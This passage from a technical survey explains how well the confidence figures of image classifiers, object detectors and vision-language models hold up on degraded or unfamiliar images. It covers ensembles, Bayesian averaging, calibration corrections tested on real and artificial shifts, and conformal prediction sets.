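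Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration works during training and uses no images from the new conditions. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that several kinds of network were best calibrated early in training. For one image classifier trained for 200 passes over its data, ECE was lowest around pass 60, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. Xie and colleagues use held-out images to choose an early stage, freeze a copy of the network there, and use the copy as a reference for further training.

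The reference enters the training loss in two ways. One term penalises the network when its probabilities for a training image move away from those of the early copy. The other uses the early copy's features. For each class, the method averages the features of its training images, giving more weight to those that the early copy classified confidently. It then measures how close each image lies to every class average and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. An image halfway between two classes receives similar probabilities for both, and the second term pulls the network's output towards these. The full loss is

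$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\Vert\, p) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\, p)$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss, q holds the probabilities from the class averages, and D_KL measures how much the second set of probabilities differs from the first. Xie and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for α and β.

On three collections of small photographs, the method reduced ECE from 3.36% to 0.54%, from 9.19% to 1.28% and from 5.54% to 1.38%, with slightly higher accuracy each time. Using a later copy as the reference gave 2.14%, 6.24% and 3.63%, so the early timing accounts for much of the benefit. The paper's comparisons do not include temperature scaling, the alternative that needs the least computation. On artificially corrupted images, the paper reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of severity. But the early copy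 was trained only on clean images. It can preserve uncertainty about images that were already hard, but nothing in the loss requires lower confidence when blur makes an easy image hard.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Every network processes the image, and the system averages their probabilities. Ensembles often have five or ten members, which multiplies the computation needed to train and run them. If one network takes 20 milliseconds, ten in succession take 200, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 3 metres. This delay is usually acceptable in a hospital, but a car needs extra hardware to run the networks in parallel.

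Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, and developers normally disable it once the network is in use. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, processes the same image many times with different units switched off, and averages the results. This avoids training several networks, but each image still has to be processed many times.

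Both methods also show how far the predictions disagree. For M sets of probabilities p_m with average p̄, the entropy H of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first part is the average uncertainty within each prediction, which researchers commonly interpret as aleatoric. The second part, the mutual information I, measures disagreement between the predictions and is usually interpreted as epistemic.

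| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and the first row does not add up exactly because of rounding. The average is 0.5 in both rows, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell whether the two networks' predictions conflict or both indicate an ambiguous image.

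The method relies on networks agreeing where training data are plentiful and differing where they are sparse. *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* (Dünger, Mäusel and colleagues, 2025), a review of models that predict radiotherapy results, illustrates this with two models fitted to the same data points. Ideally, the members of an ensemble would disagree more on scans from a new machine or protocol, but nothing guarantees this. If every member had learned the rule 8x in the one-feature example, all of them would give 98% at x = 0.5 on a grainy image. Mutual information would be zero, and the average would be as overconfident as any single member.

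When the members do differ, averaging lowers confidence. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.40 to the same answer, the average is 0.79. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the members, which helps if they are overconfident. If each member is well calibrated, the ensemble can become underconfident, because averaging usually raises accuracy while lowering confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated average, and experiments in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members. In their own tests, ensembles were better calibrated under shift when each member was corrected before averaging.

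### Altered copies and evidential networks

Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of an image, such as flipped, slightly cropped or brightened versions, and averages the probabilities. It needs no retraining. A prediction that changes under harmless alterations is probably unreliable. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner followed it with a calibration step in the skin-cancer tests mentioned in the previous section. The method's value depends on the choice of alterations. A flipped copy of a blurred photograph is still blurred, so the network may make the same confident mistake on both.

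An evidential network is designed to estimate, in a single pass, how much evidence supports each answer. It outputs a non-negative value e_k for each of K classes. With S = Σ(e_k + 1), the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. For two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives a probability of 0.9 for the first class and an uncertainty of 0.2, while evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.02. With no evidence, each class has a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1.

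The main criticism is that this evidence is not a count of anything. Each training image comes with one label and no information about how much evidence the network should assign. For a group of similar images with mixed labels, the usual loss keeps falling as the evidence grows in the right proportions, so developers add a penalty to limit the evidence. The final amount of evidence then depends partly on the strength of that penalty, and low uncertainty does not show that the network was trained on many similar images. Xie and colleagues mention a later variant designed to suppress spurious and excessive evidence.

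### Why full Bayesian averaging can do worse

Ensembles and dropout are often described as cheap substitutes for a Bayesian neural network. Such a network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of its weights. Training data D make some settings more probable and others less so, and the result is the posterior. The prediction for a new image is an average over every setting w, weighted by its posterior probability:

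$$p(y\mid x) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

In principle, this should work well on unfamiliar images. Many settings fit the training data, but they should disagree about images unlike those data, so the average of their predictions should become uncertain.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that Bayesian averaging can reduce accuracy when images are degraded. The researchers approximated the posterior very closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method of drawing sample network settings from it. On clean photographs, the Bayesian network's accuracy was over five percentage points higher than that of the same architecture with ordinary training. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

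The cause is clearest with handwritten digits. In the standard collection of these images, the corner pixels are always black (value zero). The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights for the corner pixels do not affect any training prediction, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sample from the posterior therefore gives these weights random values, which affect the prediction when noise or fog brightens the corners.

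The effect can be large. Suppose 100 pixels that were always black now have the value 0.5, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1. Their combined contribution to a unit in the first layer has a standard deviation of 5. Averaging over many weight settings does not cancel this out, because a ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged but sets negative ones to zero. If a unit should receive −2 and output zero, random contributions of +5 and −5 change its input to 3 and −7. The outputs are 3 and 0, which average to 1.5 instead of zero.

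Ordinary training avoids the problem by looking for only the most probable setting of the weights. With the usual bell-shaped prior centred on zero, this amounts to penalising large weights, which is known as weight decay. If a weight does not affect the training predictions, the penalty shrinks it to zero, so the corner pixels do not affect the network's output even after they brighten. A deep ensemble averages several such networks and is protected in the same way, and Monte Carlo dropout is closely related to this kind of training. The cruder approximations can therefore be more robust than the accurate one. The protection depends on the penalty, because without it the unused weights stay at their random starting values. Guo and colleagues noted in 2017 that developers increasingly trained networks with little or no weight decay.

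Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for black pixels and, more generally, for any linear relation that holds exactly across the training images, such as two pixels always having the same value. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, the relevant relations are those within the patches that the filters cover. Noise tends to break such relations, while shifting or rotating an image tends to preserve them. The experiments largely followed this pattern. On digits, Bayesian networks were competitive after shifts and rotations but struggled with noise. With fog or changed brightness, the accuracy of one version fell to the level of guessing, while that of a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. These results are for accuracy and do not show how far confidence fell along with it.

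Their remedy is a different prior for the first layer. It allows weights to vary only in directions in which the training images themselves vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training pixels, the new prior is

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

If the training images never vary along a direction, Σ contributes nothing there, and the prior variance is the tiny constant ε. This keeps the weights along that direction close to zero, as weight decay does. The developer can compute Σ from the training images without their labels.

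With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, and they improved most on noise. However, a convolutional network trained on digits gained little and needed a further prior that restricts the sum of the weights, and the Bayesian average was still less accurate than ordinary training on photographs with altered contrast. The method also needs far more computation than most imaging products could support. Even for small networks, sampling took several hours on eight specialised processors.

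## How well do confidence figures hold up on degraded or unfamiliar images?

Researchers test confidence figures on two kinds of altered images. Some researchers degrade clean images with software, which lets them compare each image with its blurred or darkened copy. Others use images from another scanner, laboratory or city, where the changes are real but several happen at once. A method that does well on one kind of test may help little on the other.

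### Artificial corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard artificial test, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet photographs at graded severities. The paper measured accuracy and found that robustness had barely improved between AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet classifiers, from 2015. Corruption reduced accuracy from its clean-image level by about as much for ResNet as for AlexNet.

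In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues extended this kind of test to uncertainty. They believed theirs was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods under dataset shift. Calibration worsened as the shift became more severe, and deep ensembles performed best. These results are seven years old, but they made ensembles the baseline for newer methods. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues that also favored ensembles, which were more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method.

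Much of the later work on calibration under shift used only corrupted copies of standard photograph collections. Roschewitz and colleagues considered this too narrow because earlier research had shown that findings from artificial shifts do not always hold for real ones.

### Real changes of scanner, stain and site

The researchers trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks. In each task, the shifted test images differed from the training images in a way a deployed system could encounter, although the last row of the table shows an extreme case.

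| Task | What differs in the shifted images | Possible answers | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | Scanner model or image type | 4 | 152,996 |
| Normal or diseased chest X-ray | Scanner, population, prevalence | 2 | 25,000 |
| Grade of diabetic eye disease | Scanner, population, prevalence | 5 | 5,406 |
| Pathology slides | Staining, at two other hospitals | 2 | 119,958 |
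| Animals in wildlife-camera pictures | Location, prevalence | 182 | 57,752 |
| Photographs of living things (Living17) | Mix of subtypes in each class | 17 | 1,700 |
| Photographs of 30 broad categories (Entity30) | Mix of subtypes in each class | 30 | Not listed |
| Objects in photographs (DomainNet) | Paintings, sketches and other drawings | 345 | 124,702 |

For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues combined six network designs with five training methods, producing 240 classifiers across all tasks, each trained from random starting weights. Another 180 classifiers started from foundation models, large networks that other developers had already trained on very large image collections. The researchers then applied ten variants of post-hoc correction, which uses methods such as temperature scaling without changing the trained network.

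For single networks, the most useful step was adding unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to fit the correction, as energy-based calibration does. Roschewitz and colleagues used about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images and, for the simpler corrections, labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results and was at least as good as energy-based calibration, but the differences between corrections were not statistically significant once all of them used textures. The textures helped even with medical images, which they do not resemble.

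On five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pathology slides, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on images like the training set. Temperature scaling can do this because it applies the same temperature to every image. Every answer about a texture should have low confidence, so the textures raise the fitted temperature. In the one-feature example from earlier sections, a temperature of 1.6 would lower the confidence at x = 0.5 from 98% to 92% for both clean and grainy images. The correct figures are 98% for clean images from the old scanner and 73% for grainy images from the new one, so the correction introduces an error on the old scanner and removes only part of the error on the new one.

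A hospital therefore has to decide how much accuracy in its everyday confidence figures to give up for protection against a change that may never happen. The study measured ECE and the Brier score but not error-detection AUROC, so it does not show whether the correction would help staff find wrong answers. Temperature scaling could not have helped with this on the two-answer tasks, because it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

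Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature for each image, did well in Tomani and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs. On the real shifts, it substantially improved calibration for mammograms, worsened it for pathology slides when combined with some corrections, and made little difference for chest X-rays and two of the photograph tasks.

Developers who cannot correct a network's probabilities after training can instead train it with label smoothing and entropy regularisation together. This combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the Living17 and Entity30 photographs, it halved ECE compared with ordinary training. Each technique was less consistent alone.

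### Foundation models and ensembles under real shift

Classifiers that started from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction they received. Roschewitz and colleagues attributed the benefit to pretraining after comparing a pretrained network with one of the same design trained from scratch. Size does not explain it, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones. The foundation models may also have been pretrained on sketches, X-rays or wildlife pictures, which would make the shifted images more familiar to them than to the other networks. Classifiers built on foundation models still needed correction, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best balance between familiar and shifted images on six of the eight tasks.

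Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of random groups of three classifiers. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single classifiers, whichever correction was used. Applying temperature scaling before averaging always gave a lower error on shifted images than applying it afterwards, but on five tasks it gave a higher error on familiar images.

A likely reason is that averaging well-calibrated members makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident on familiar images, which offsets part of the overconfidence that appears under shift. A correction fitted after averaging removes both the underconfidence and this protection. This may also explain why textures helped single networks but often harmed ensembles, since they further lower confidence that averaging has already lowered. The best results overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, applying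 ordinary temperature scaling to each, and then averaging them.

This result, on more realistic data, supports the 2019 finding about ensembles. But all eight tasks require one answer for a whole image, and only some of the shifts involve poorer image quality. Others, such as a different tissue stain or a different mix of animals, do not remove information from the image.

### Calibration for every pixel

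A segmentation network labels every pixel of a picture or every voxel (3D pixel) of a scan. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) compared methods for correcting these networks' confidence figures in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, using brain-tumour MRI, street scenes and aerial pictures of roads. They trained an ensemble of five networks for each dataset and fitted every correction on 50 labelled images. Results largely stabilised with 25 or more images, so a hospital or vehicle maker would not need a large calibration set.

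The ensembles produced better segmentations, but their confidence still needed correcting. On street scenes, averaging the five networks' probabilities lowered expected calibration error from 0.063 for a single network to 0.044, and temperature scaling then reduced it to 0.011.

ECE can be misleading on the tumour scans because most voxels are easy background, and these dominate the measure. Temperature scaling reduced the ensemble's ECE on these scans from 0.340 to 0.005. But when Kirscher and colleagues gave every confidence bin equal weight, however few voxels it contained, the error rose from 0.087 to 0.146. A third measure, which gives more weight to voxels near the boundaries of the true regions, rose slightly from 0.041 to 0.046. A surgeon or radiotherapist who uses the map to judge the edge of a tumour depends on these boundary voxels, which contribute little to ECE.

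More flexible corrections can also change the segmentation itself. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights to the class scores, changed the labels of only about 0.1% of voxels in the tumour scans, but these lay mainly along tumour boundaries. Of the changes, 74.8% were harmful and 18.6% beneficial. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100, fell from 76.9 to 68.4. Kirscher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rousseau and colleagues that had already observed such losses in medical segmentation. Kirscher and colleagues constructed corrections that cannot change the most probable label, and on tumours and street scenes these were mostly as well calibrated as the unrestricted versions.

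The study also gives reason to doubt free energy, one of the signs of unfamiliarity described in the previous section. Free energy depends on a constant shared by all the class scores, which Kirscher and colleagues treat as arbitrary. They recommend corrections that ignore this constant unless the developer models it deliberately, as energy-based calibration does. On street scenes, a version of matrix scaling that ignores it lowered ECE from 0.045 to 0.034 and boundary-weighted error from 0.156 to 0.098. Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant advantage for energy-based calibration once other methods also used textures. Together these results suggest that the constant adds little useful information, though neither study tested it as a detector of blur or fog.

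Kirscher and colleagues found the same patterns when they applied corruptions such as fog, blur and noise to the street scenes, and heavier corruption often made the patterns stronger. For example, ensembles still needed correcting, and flexible corrections still damaged the segmentation. The corruption tests covered only street scenes, so the tumour results apply only to scans of ordinary quality.

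### Confidence in detected objects

A car's detector has to find each object, name it and estimate its position and size. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence figures of two such detectors, one using six cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They fitted corrections for these figures using clean recordings from city streets, then tested the corrections on other clean recordings and on versions with ten kinds of artificial fault, such as snow, changed brightness and missing lidar beams, at three severities.

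The main measure is the detection version of ECE, which compares confidence with the share of reported objects that are real. The table gives it in percentage points, and results for corrupted recordings are averaged over all faults and severities.

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all object types | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
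| Isotonic regression for each object type | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Calibration was worse on corrupted recordings in every row of the table by Beemelmanns and colleagues. With isotonic regression for each object type, the lidar detector's calibration error rose from 1.9 to 7.1 points, still less than a third of the uncorrected error. They write that under corruption, detectors with ordinary corrections perform close to the uncalibrated detector. Their table supports this for the camera detector when one correction covers all object types, but not when each type has its own correction.

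The density adjustment, the paper's own contribution, applies density-aware calibration to each detected object by comparing its internal features with those of correctly detected objects in training. It improved results in almost every comparison, but reduced the error by only about 0.2 points more than isotonic regression for each object type. The benefit also depended on a slow density estimator, which took about 9 milliseconds for a batch of 300 objects on a data-centre processor. A simpler estimator took 0.6 milliseconds but left the camera detector's error almost unchanged, at 7.43 points compared with 7.45 without any density adjustment.

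The adjustment helped more in two other tests. On corrupted data, it reduced the lidar detector's calibration error for object positions from 5.3 to 4.0 points. For a camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, it reduced the detection error from 5.1 to 3.6 points. The move from Boston to Singapore changes the streets and vehicles but does not necessarily degrade the images.

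The advantage of ensembles in classification does not necessarily carry over to object detection. Even on clean recordings, an ensemble of six camera detectors had a slightly higher calibration error than one uncorrected detector (9.1 points against 8.6) and scored lower on a standard accuracy measure (33.2 against 38.3). The difficulty lies in combining the detectors' outputs. Classifiers all give probabilities for the same list of classes, but each detector returns its own set of boxes, and software has to decide which boxes refer to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

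These calibration errors also leave out serious misses, because they cover only the objects that the detector reported with enough confidence. If fog hides a pedestrian so completely that the detector reports nothing, there is no confidence figure to compare with the truth, so the miss does not affect the calibration error. A detector that reports fewer objects in fog could still be well calibrated on the ones it reports.

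### Confidence that a model states in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. A user can ask it how confident it is (stated confidence), or a developer can read the probabilities it assigned to the words or parts of words in its answer (internal confidence). *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compared the two on degraded images, using two openly available models, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, each with about two billion parameters.

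For each of 100 food photographs, the models chose the dish from four options. Ferdous repeated the test after using software to compress, blur, darken, brighten, rotate or coarsen the pictures, each at three severities. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens (pieces of text) in the model's answer. This table gives selected results for Qwen2-VL.

| Images | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approx.) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
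|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe compression | 0.95 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe coarsening | 0.92 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe brightening | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition and usually did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Internal confidence separated them well except in severe low light, which software simulated by reducing brightness to 15% and adding noise. There, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, but stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and internal confidence by 0.057. SmolVLM had the same problem in severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 while its internal confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.84.

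With four options, an accuracy of 0.22 is about what guessing would give. If all the answers are guesses, chance decides which ones are right, so no confidence figure can reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones, and the AUROC will be near 0.5. Confidence should still have fallen to about 0.25. But it hardly moved, so a threshold chosen on well-lit photographs would probably accept many of the guesses. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers.

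Temperature scaling made this failure worse. On clean images, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 0.90 for answers that were right 99% of the time, so the correction fitted on those images raised it. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

Ferdous calls the difference in AUROC between stated and internal confidence statistically robust in four conditions, because the intervals around the two values do not overlap. In all four, accuracy was 0.99, so each AUROC depends on about one wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling the same answers, so they cannot show how other mistakes would have ranked. The results for severe blur, severe coarsening and moderate low light are better evidence, because each rests on seven or eight mistakes and the intervals still do not overlap.

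The wording of the prompt may also have affected stated confidence. Ferdous chose the prompt after trying three versions on five images. It included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, close to the figures that Qwen2-VL then gave. SmolVLM almost never produced a usable confidence figure. Its internal confidence had AUROC values from 0.54 to 0.96, and several were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The study has one author, two small models and one set of food photographs, so it cannot establish a general rule. Ferdous also cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that stated confidence from language models tuned with human feedback could be better calibrated than estimates of the models' internal probabilities.

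According to Ferdous, *Know What You Do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three larger commercial models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on images with noise, defocus blur and compression at five severities. Stated confidence was too high throughout, and ECE increased with severity. Calibration was better when models refused to answer more often; the four-option food test did not allow refusals. The researchers could not examine internal confidence because the suppliers did not provide token probabilities.

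Those three models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their suppliers have since replaced them several times. Newer models may recognise poor images better or refuse more appropriately, so the 2025 results are no substitute for testing the model that a hospital or vehicle maker plans to use.

### What artificial corruption can show

When researchers corrupt an image artificially, the patient or street scene and the correct answer stay the same, so any change in accuracy or confidence comes from the damage. Testing several levels of severity can also reveal a sudden failure. Qwen2-VL was still right 92% of the time in moderate low light, so a test that stopped there would have missed the collapse in accuracy at the next level.

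An average over many corruptions can hide a failure in one of them. Across the 18 degraded conditions in Ferdous's results, temperature scaling lowered the mean ECE of Qwen2-VL's stated confidence from 0.114 to 0.069, but it worsened calibration in the most dangerous condition. Beemelmanns and colleagues average over ten faults and three severities, which could hide similar differences.

The choice of corruptions affects the average too. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks that perform well under one also tend to perform well under the other. A benchmark with four similar kinds of blur and one kind of darkness mostly measures resistance to blur, so its score would be a poor guide to how well a network performs in a car that drives mainly at night.

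Artificial damage may also differ physically from real damage. Ferdous darkened finished photographs, but a camera at night lengthens the exposure or amplifies the signal, which adds motion blur or noise before the camera's software processes the picture. The same tests simulated glare by brightening the whole image, though a low sun may wash out only one part.

Real degradation is often related to the scene or the patient. Cataracts, which cloud retinal photographs, are more common in older people, who may also have more eye disease. The mix of road users changes at night, and so does their behavior. Corrupted copies of clear daytime images leave out these connections.

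The mixed results for density-aware calibration show that it is risky to choose a method based on tests with artificially corrupted photographs. The real datasets also differed in patients, prevalence and staining, so the results do not show that artificial corruption was the wrong test of image quality. A study could separate the effect of image quality from these other differences by imaging the same patients on two scanners, or the same road scene in clear weather and in fog.

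## Can a guaranteed error rate survive a change in image quality?

Temperature scaling and similar corrections improve a network's probabilities without guaranteeing anything about them. Conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a prediction set that is guaranteed to contain the true answer at a rate the developer chooses in advance. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, but it requires new images to come from the same source as those used to set up the method.

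### How split conformal prediction works

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, which has four steps.

1. The developer sets aside n labelled images that the network did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Each image gets a score, which is one minus the probability the network gave to the true answer. A high score means the network did badly.
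3. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, the system scores every possible answer as if it were the true one, and the set includes each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an α of 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. For a retinal photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for mild disease and 0.38 for moderate disease, the set includes both grades. If no grade reaches 0.35, the set is empty.

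The method works because of a fact about ranks. Suppose the 99 calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The true answer's score on the new image is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true answer in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

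where the upper limit assumes no tied scores. Images drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. Nothing in the argument requires a good network, but a poor one produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid coverage, with sets that contain a random selection of answers.

### What the average leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over patients or scenes and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, a particular hospital's true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

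Coverage can differ much more between patient groups. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested prediction sets on photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for common moles and below it for the six other conditions, including melanoma. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled cases of every condition, including the rare ones.

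As with calibration error, a good average can hide failures on poor images. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test on small photographs, 10% of which had artificial corruptions. Ordinary conformal sets contained the correct label for 90% of images overall, but for a smaller share of the images on which the network was unreliable, as judged by its accuracy on the 50 most similar images. The paper's method gave those images larger sets, which contained the correct label more often, without increasing the average set size.

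A larger prediction set is supposed to indicate more doubt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports tests on 17,778 organ scans. One common variant's sets included the true answer for 93.2% of the images, but they almost never indicated doubt, with only 10 containing more than one answer. Six of those 10 included the true answer, though 10 sets are too few for a reliable rate. An adaptive version gave more than one answer for 1,244 images, and its sets included the true answer at least 94% of the time at every set size.

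### What happens when the images change

In the one-feature example from earlier sections, a new scanner doubles the noise and the network keeps its old rule. Sets built for 99% coverage on the old scanner include any answer with a probability of at least 0.21. On the new scanner's images, the same threshold gives 88% coverage, so the error rate rises from 1% to 12%. The share of sets that contain both "diseased" and "healthy" rises only from about 4% to 8%, so staff who monitored set sizes could miss how much the error rate had risen.

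Mehrtens and colleagues found the same kind of failure on real tissue slides. They trained networks to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three clinics and calibrated the prediction sets on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on other images from the same clinics but fell short on slides from two new clinics. It also fell short when they kept the original clinics' images and changed only the proportion that contained tumour, because coverage differed between images with and without tumour.

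Severe degradation can also produce empty sets. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports tests of sets calibrated on clean images and applied to the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, where severity runs from 1 to 5. The last column follows from the others because an empty set never contains the true answer.

| Corruption | Severity | Coverage | Answers per set | Empty sets | Coverage of non-empty sets |
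|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84% | 1.35 | 6% | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 75% | 1.36 | 10% | 83% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60% | 1.30 | 17% | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5% | 0.32 | 76% | 22% |

A system could treat an empty set as an abstention, which would catch three-quarters of the images with the most severe loss of contrast. The sets for the remaining images would look normal, with one or two answers, but only 22% of them would contain the correct one. A developer who takes small sets as a sign of precision could also misread an average set size below one.

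The most dependable repair is to recalibrate on labelled images from the new conditions. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee at the new clinics with 1,000 such images. Recalibration cannot replace lost information, though. In the one-feature example, restoring 99% coverage on the new scanner means putting both answers in 62% of the sets. The other repairs are designed to need fewer labels from the new conditions, or none.

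### Reweighting the calibration images

Weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. The weight is the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among new images}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among calibration images}}$$

An image type that is three times as common at the new site gets three times the weight when the method finds the threshold. The developer can estimate these weights without labels from the new site by training a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. If the classifier gives an image probability p of being new, the image's weight is proportional to p/(1−p).

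Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with five input variables and a shift they created by resampling. Ordinary sets covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, below the 90% target. Weighted sets covered 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with estimated ratios.

Applying the method to degraded images is harder because it needs two conditions that are hard to meet together. The relation between input and answer must stay the same, and every kind of new image must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. In the scanner example, the first condition fails if the input is x alone, and even exact weights raise coverage only from 88% to about 89%. If the input is the whole image, the relation may hold, but a calibration set of clean images contains nothing like the grainy ones, so the denominator of the ratio is zero and the weight is undefined.

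A classifier that separates old from new images has the same problem. As the degradation becomes more obvious, the classifier's estimated probability p that an image is new approaches 1, and the weight grows. In the wing-noise tests, one type of classifier sometimes returned a p of exactly 1, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99. The wing-noise data had five variables, and old and new photographs or scans can differ in far more.

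Including some degraded images in the calibration set helps, but large weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. Tibshirani and colleagues use this formula for its effective size:

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration images are grainy, and half of the images from the new scanner are. Each grainy calibration image then gets a weight of 25 and each clean one about 0.5, so the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 78 equally weighted ones. Average coverage is still correct, but coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that aiming for a higher coverage than required can make the guarantee hold for most calibration sets instead of only on average, but this produces larger prediction sets.

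### Bounding the loss

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach and prove how much coverage can be lost when the data change in any way at all:

$$P(\text{true answer in set}) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i$$

Here d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if calibration case i and the new case swapped places. It is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, and ranges from 0 to 1. The weights w̃_i are fixed in advance and add up to slightly less than 1.

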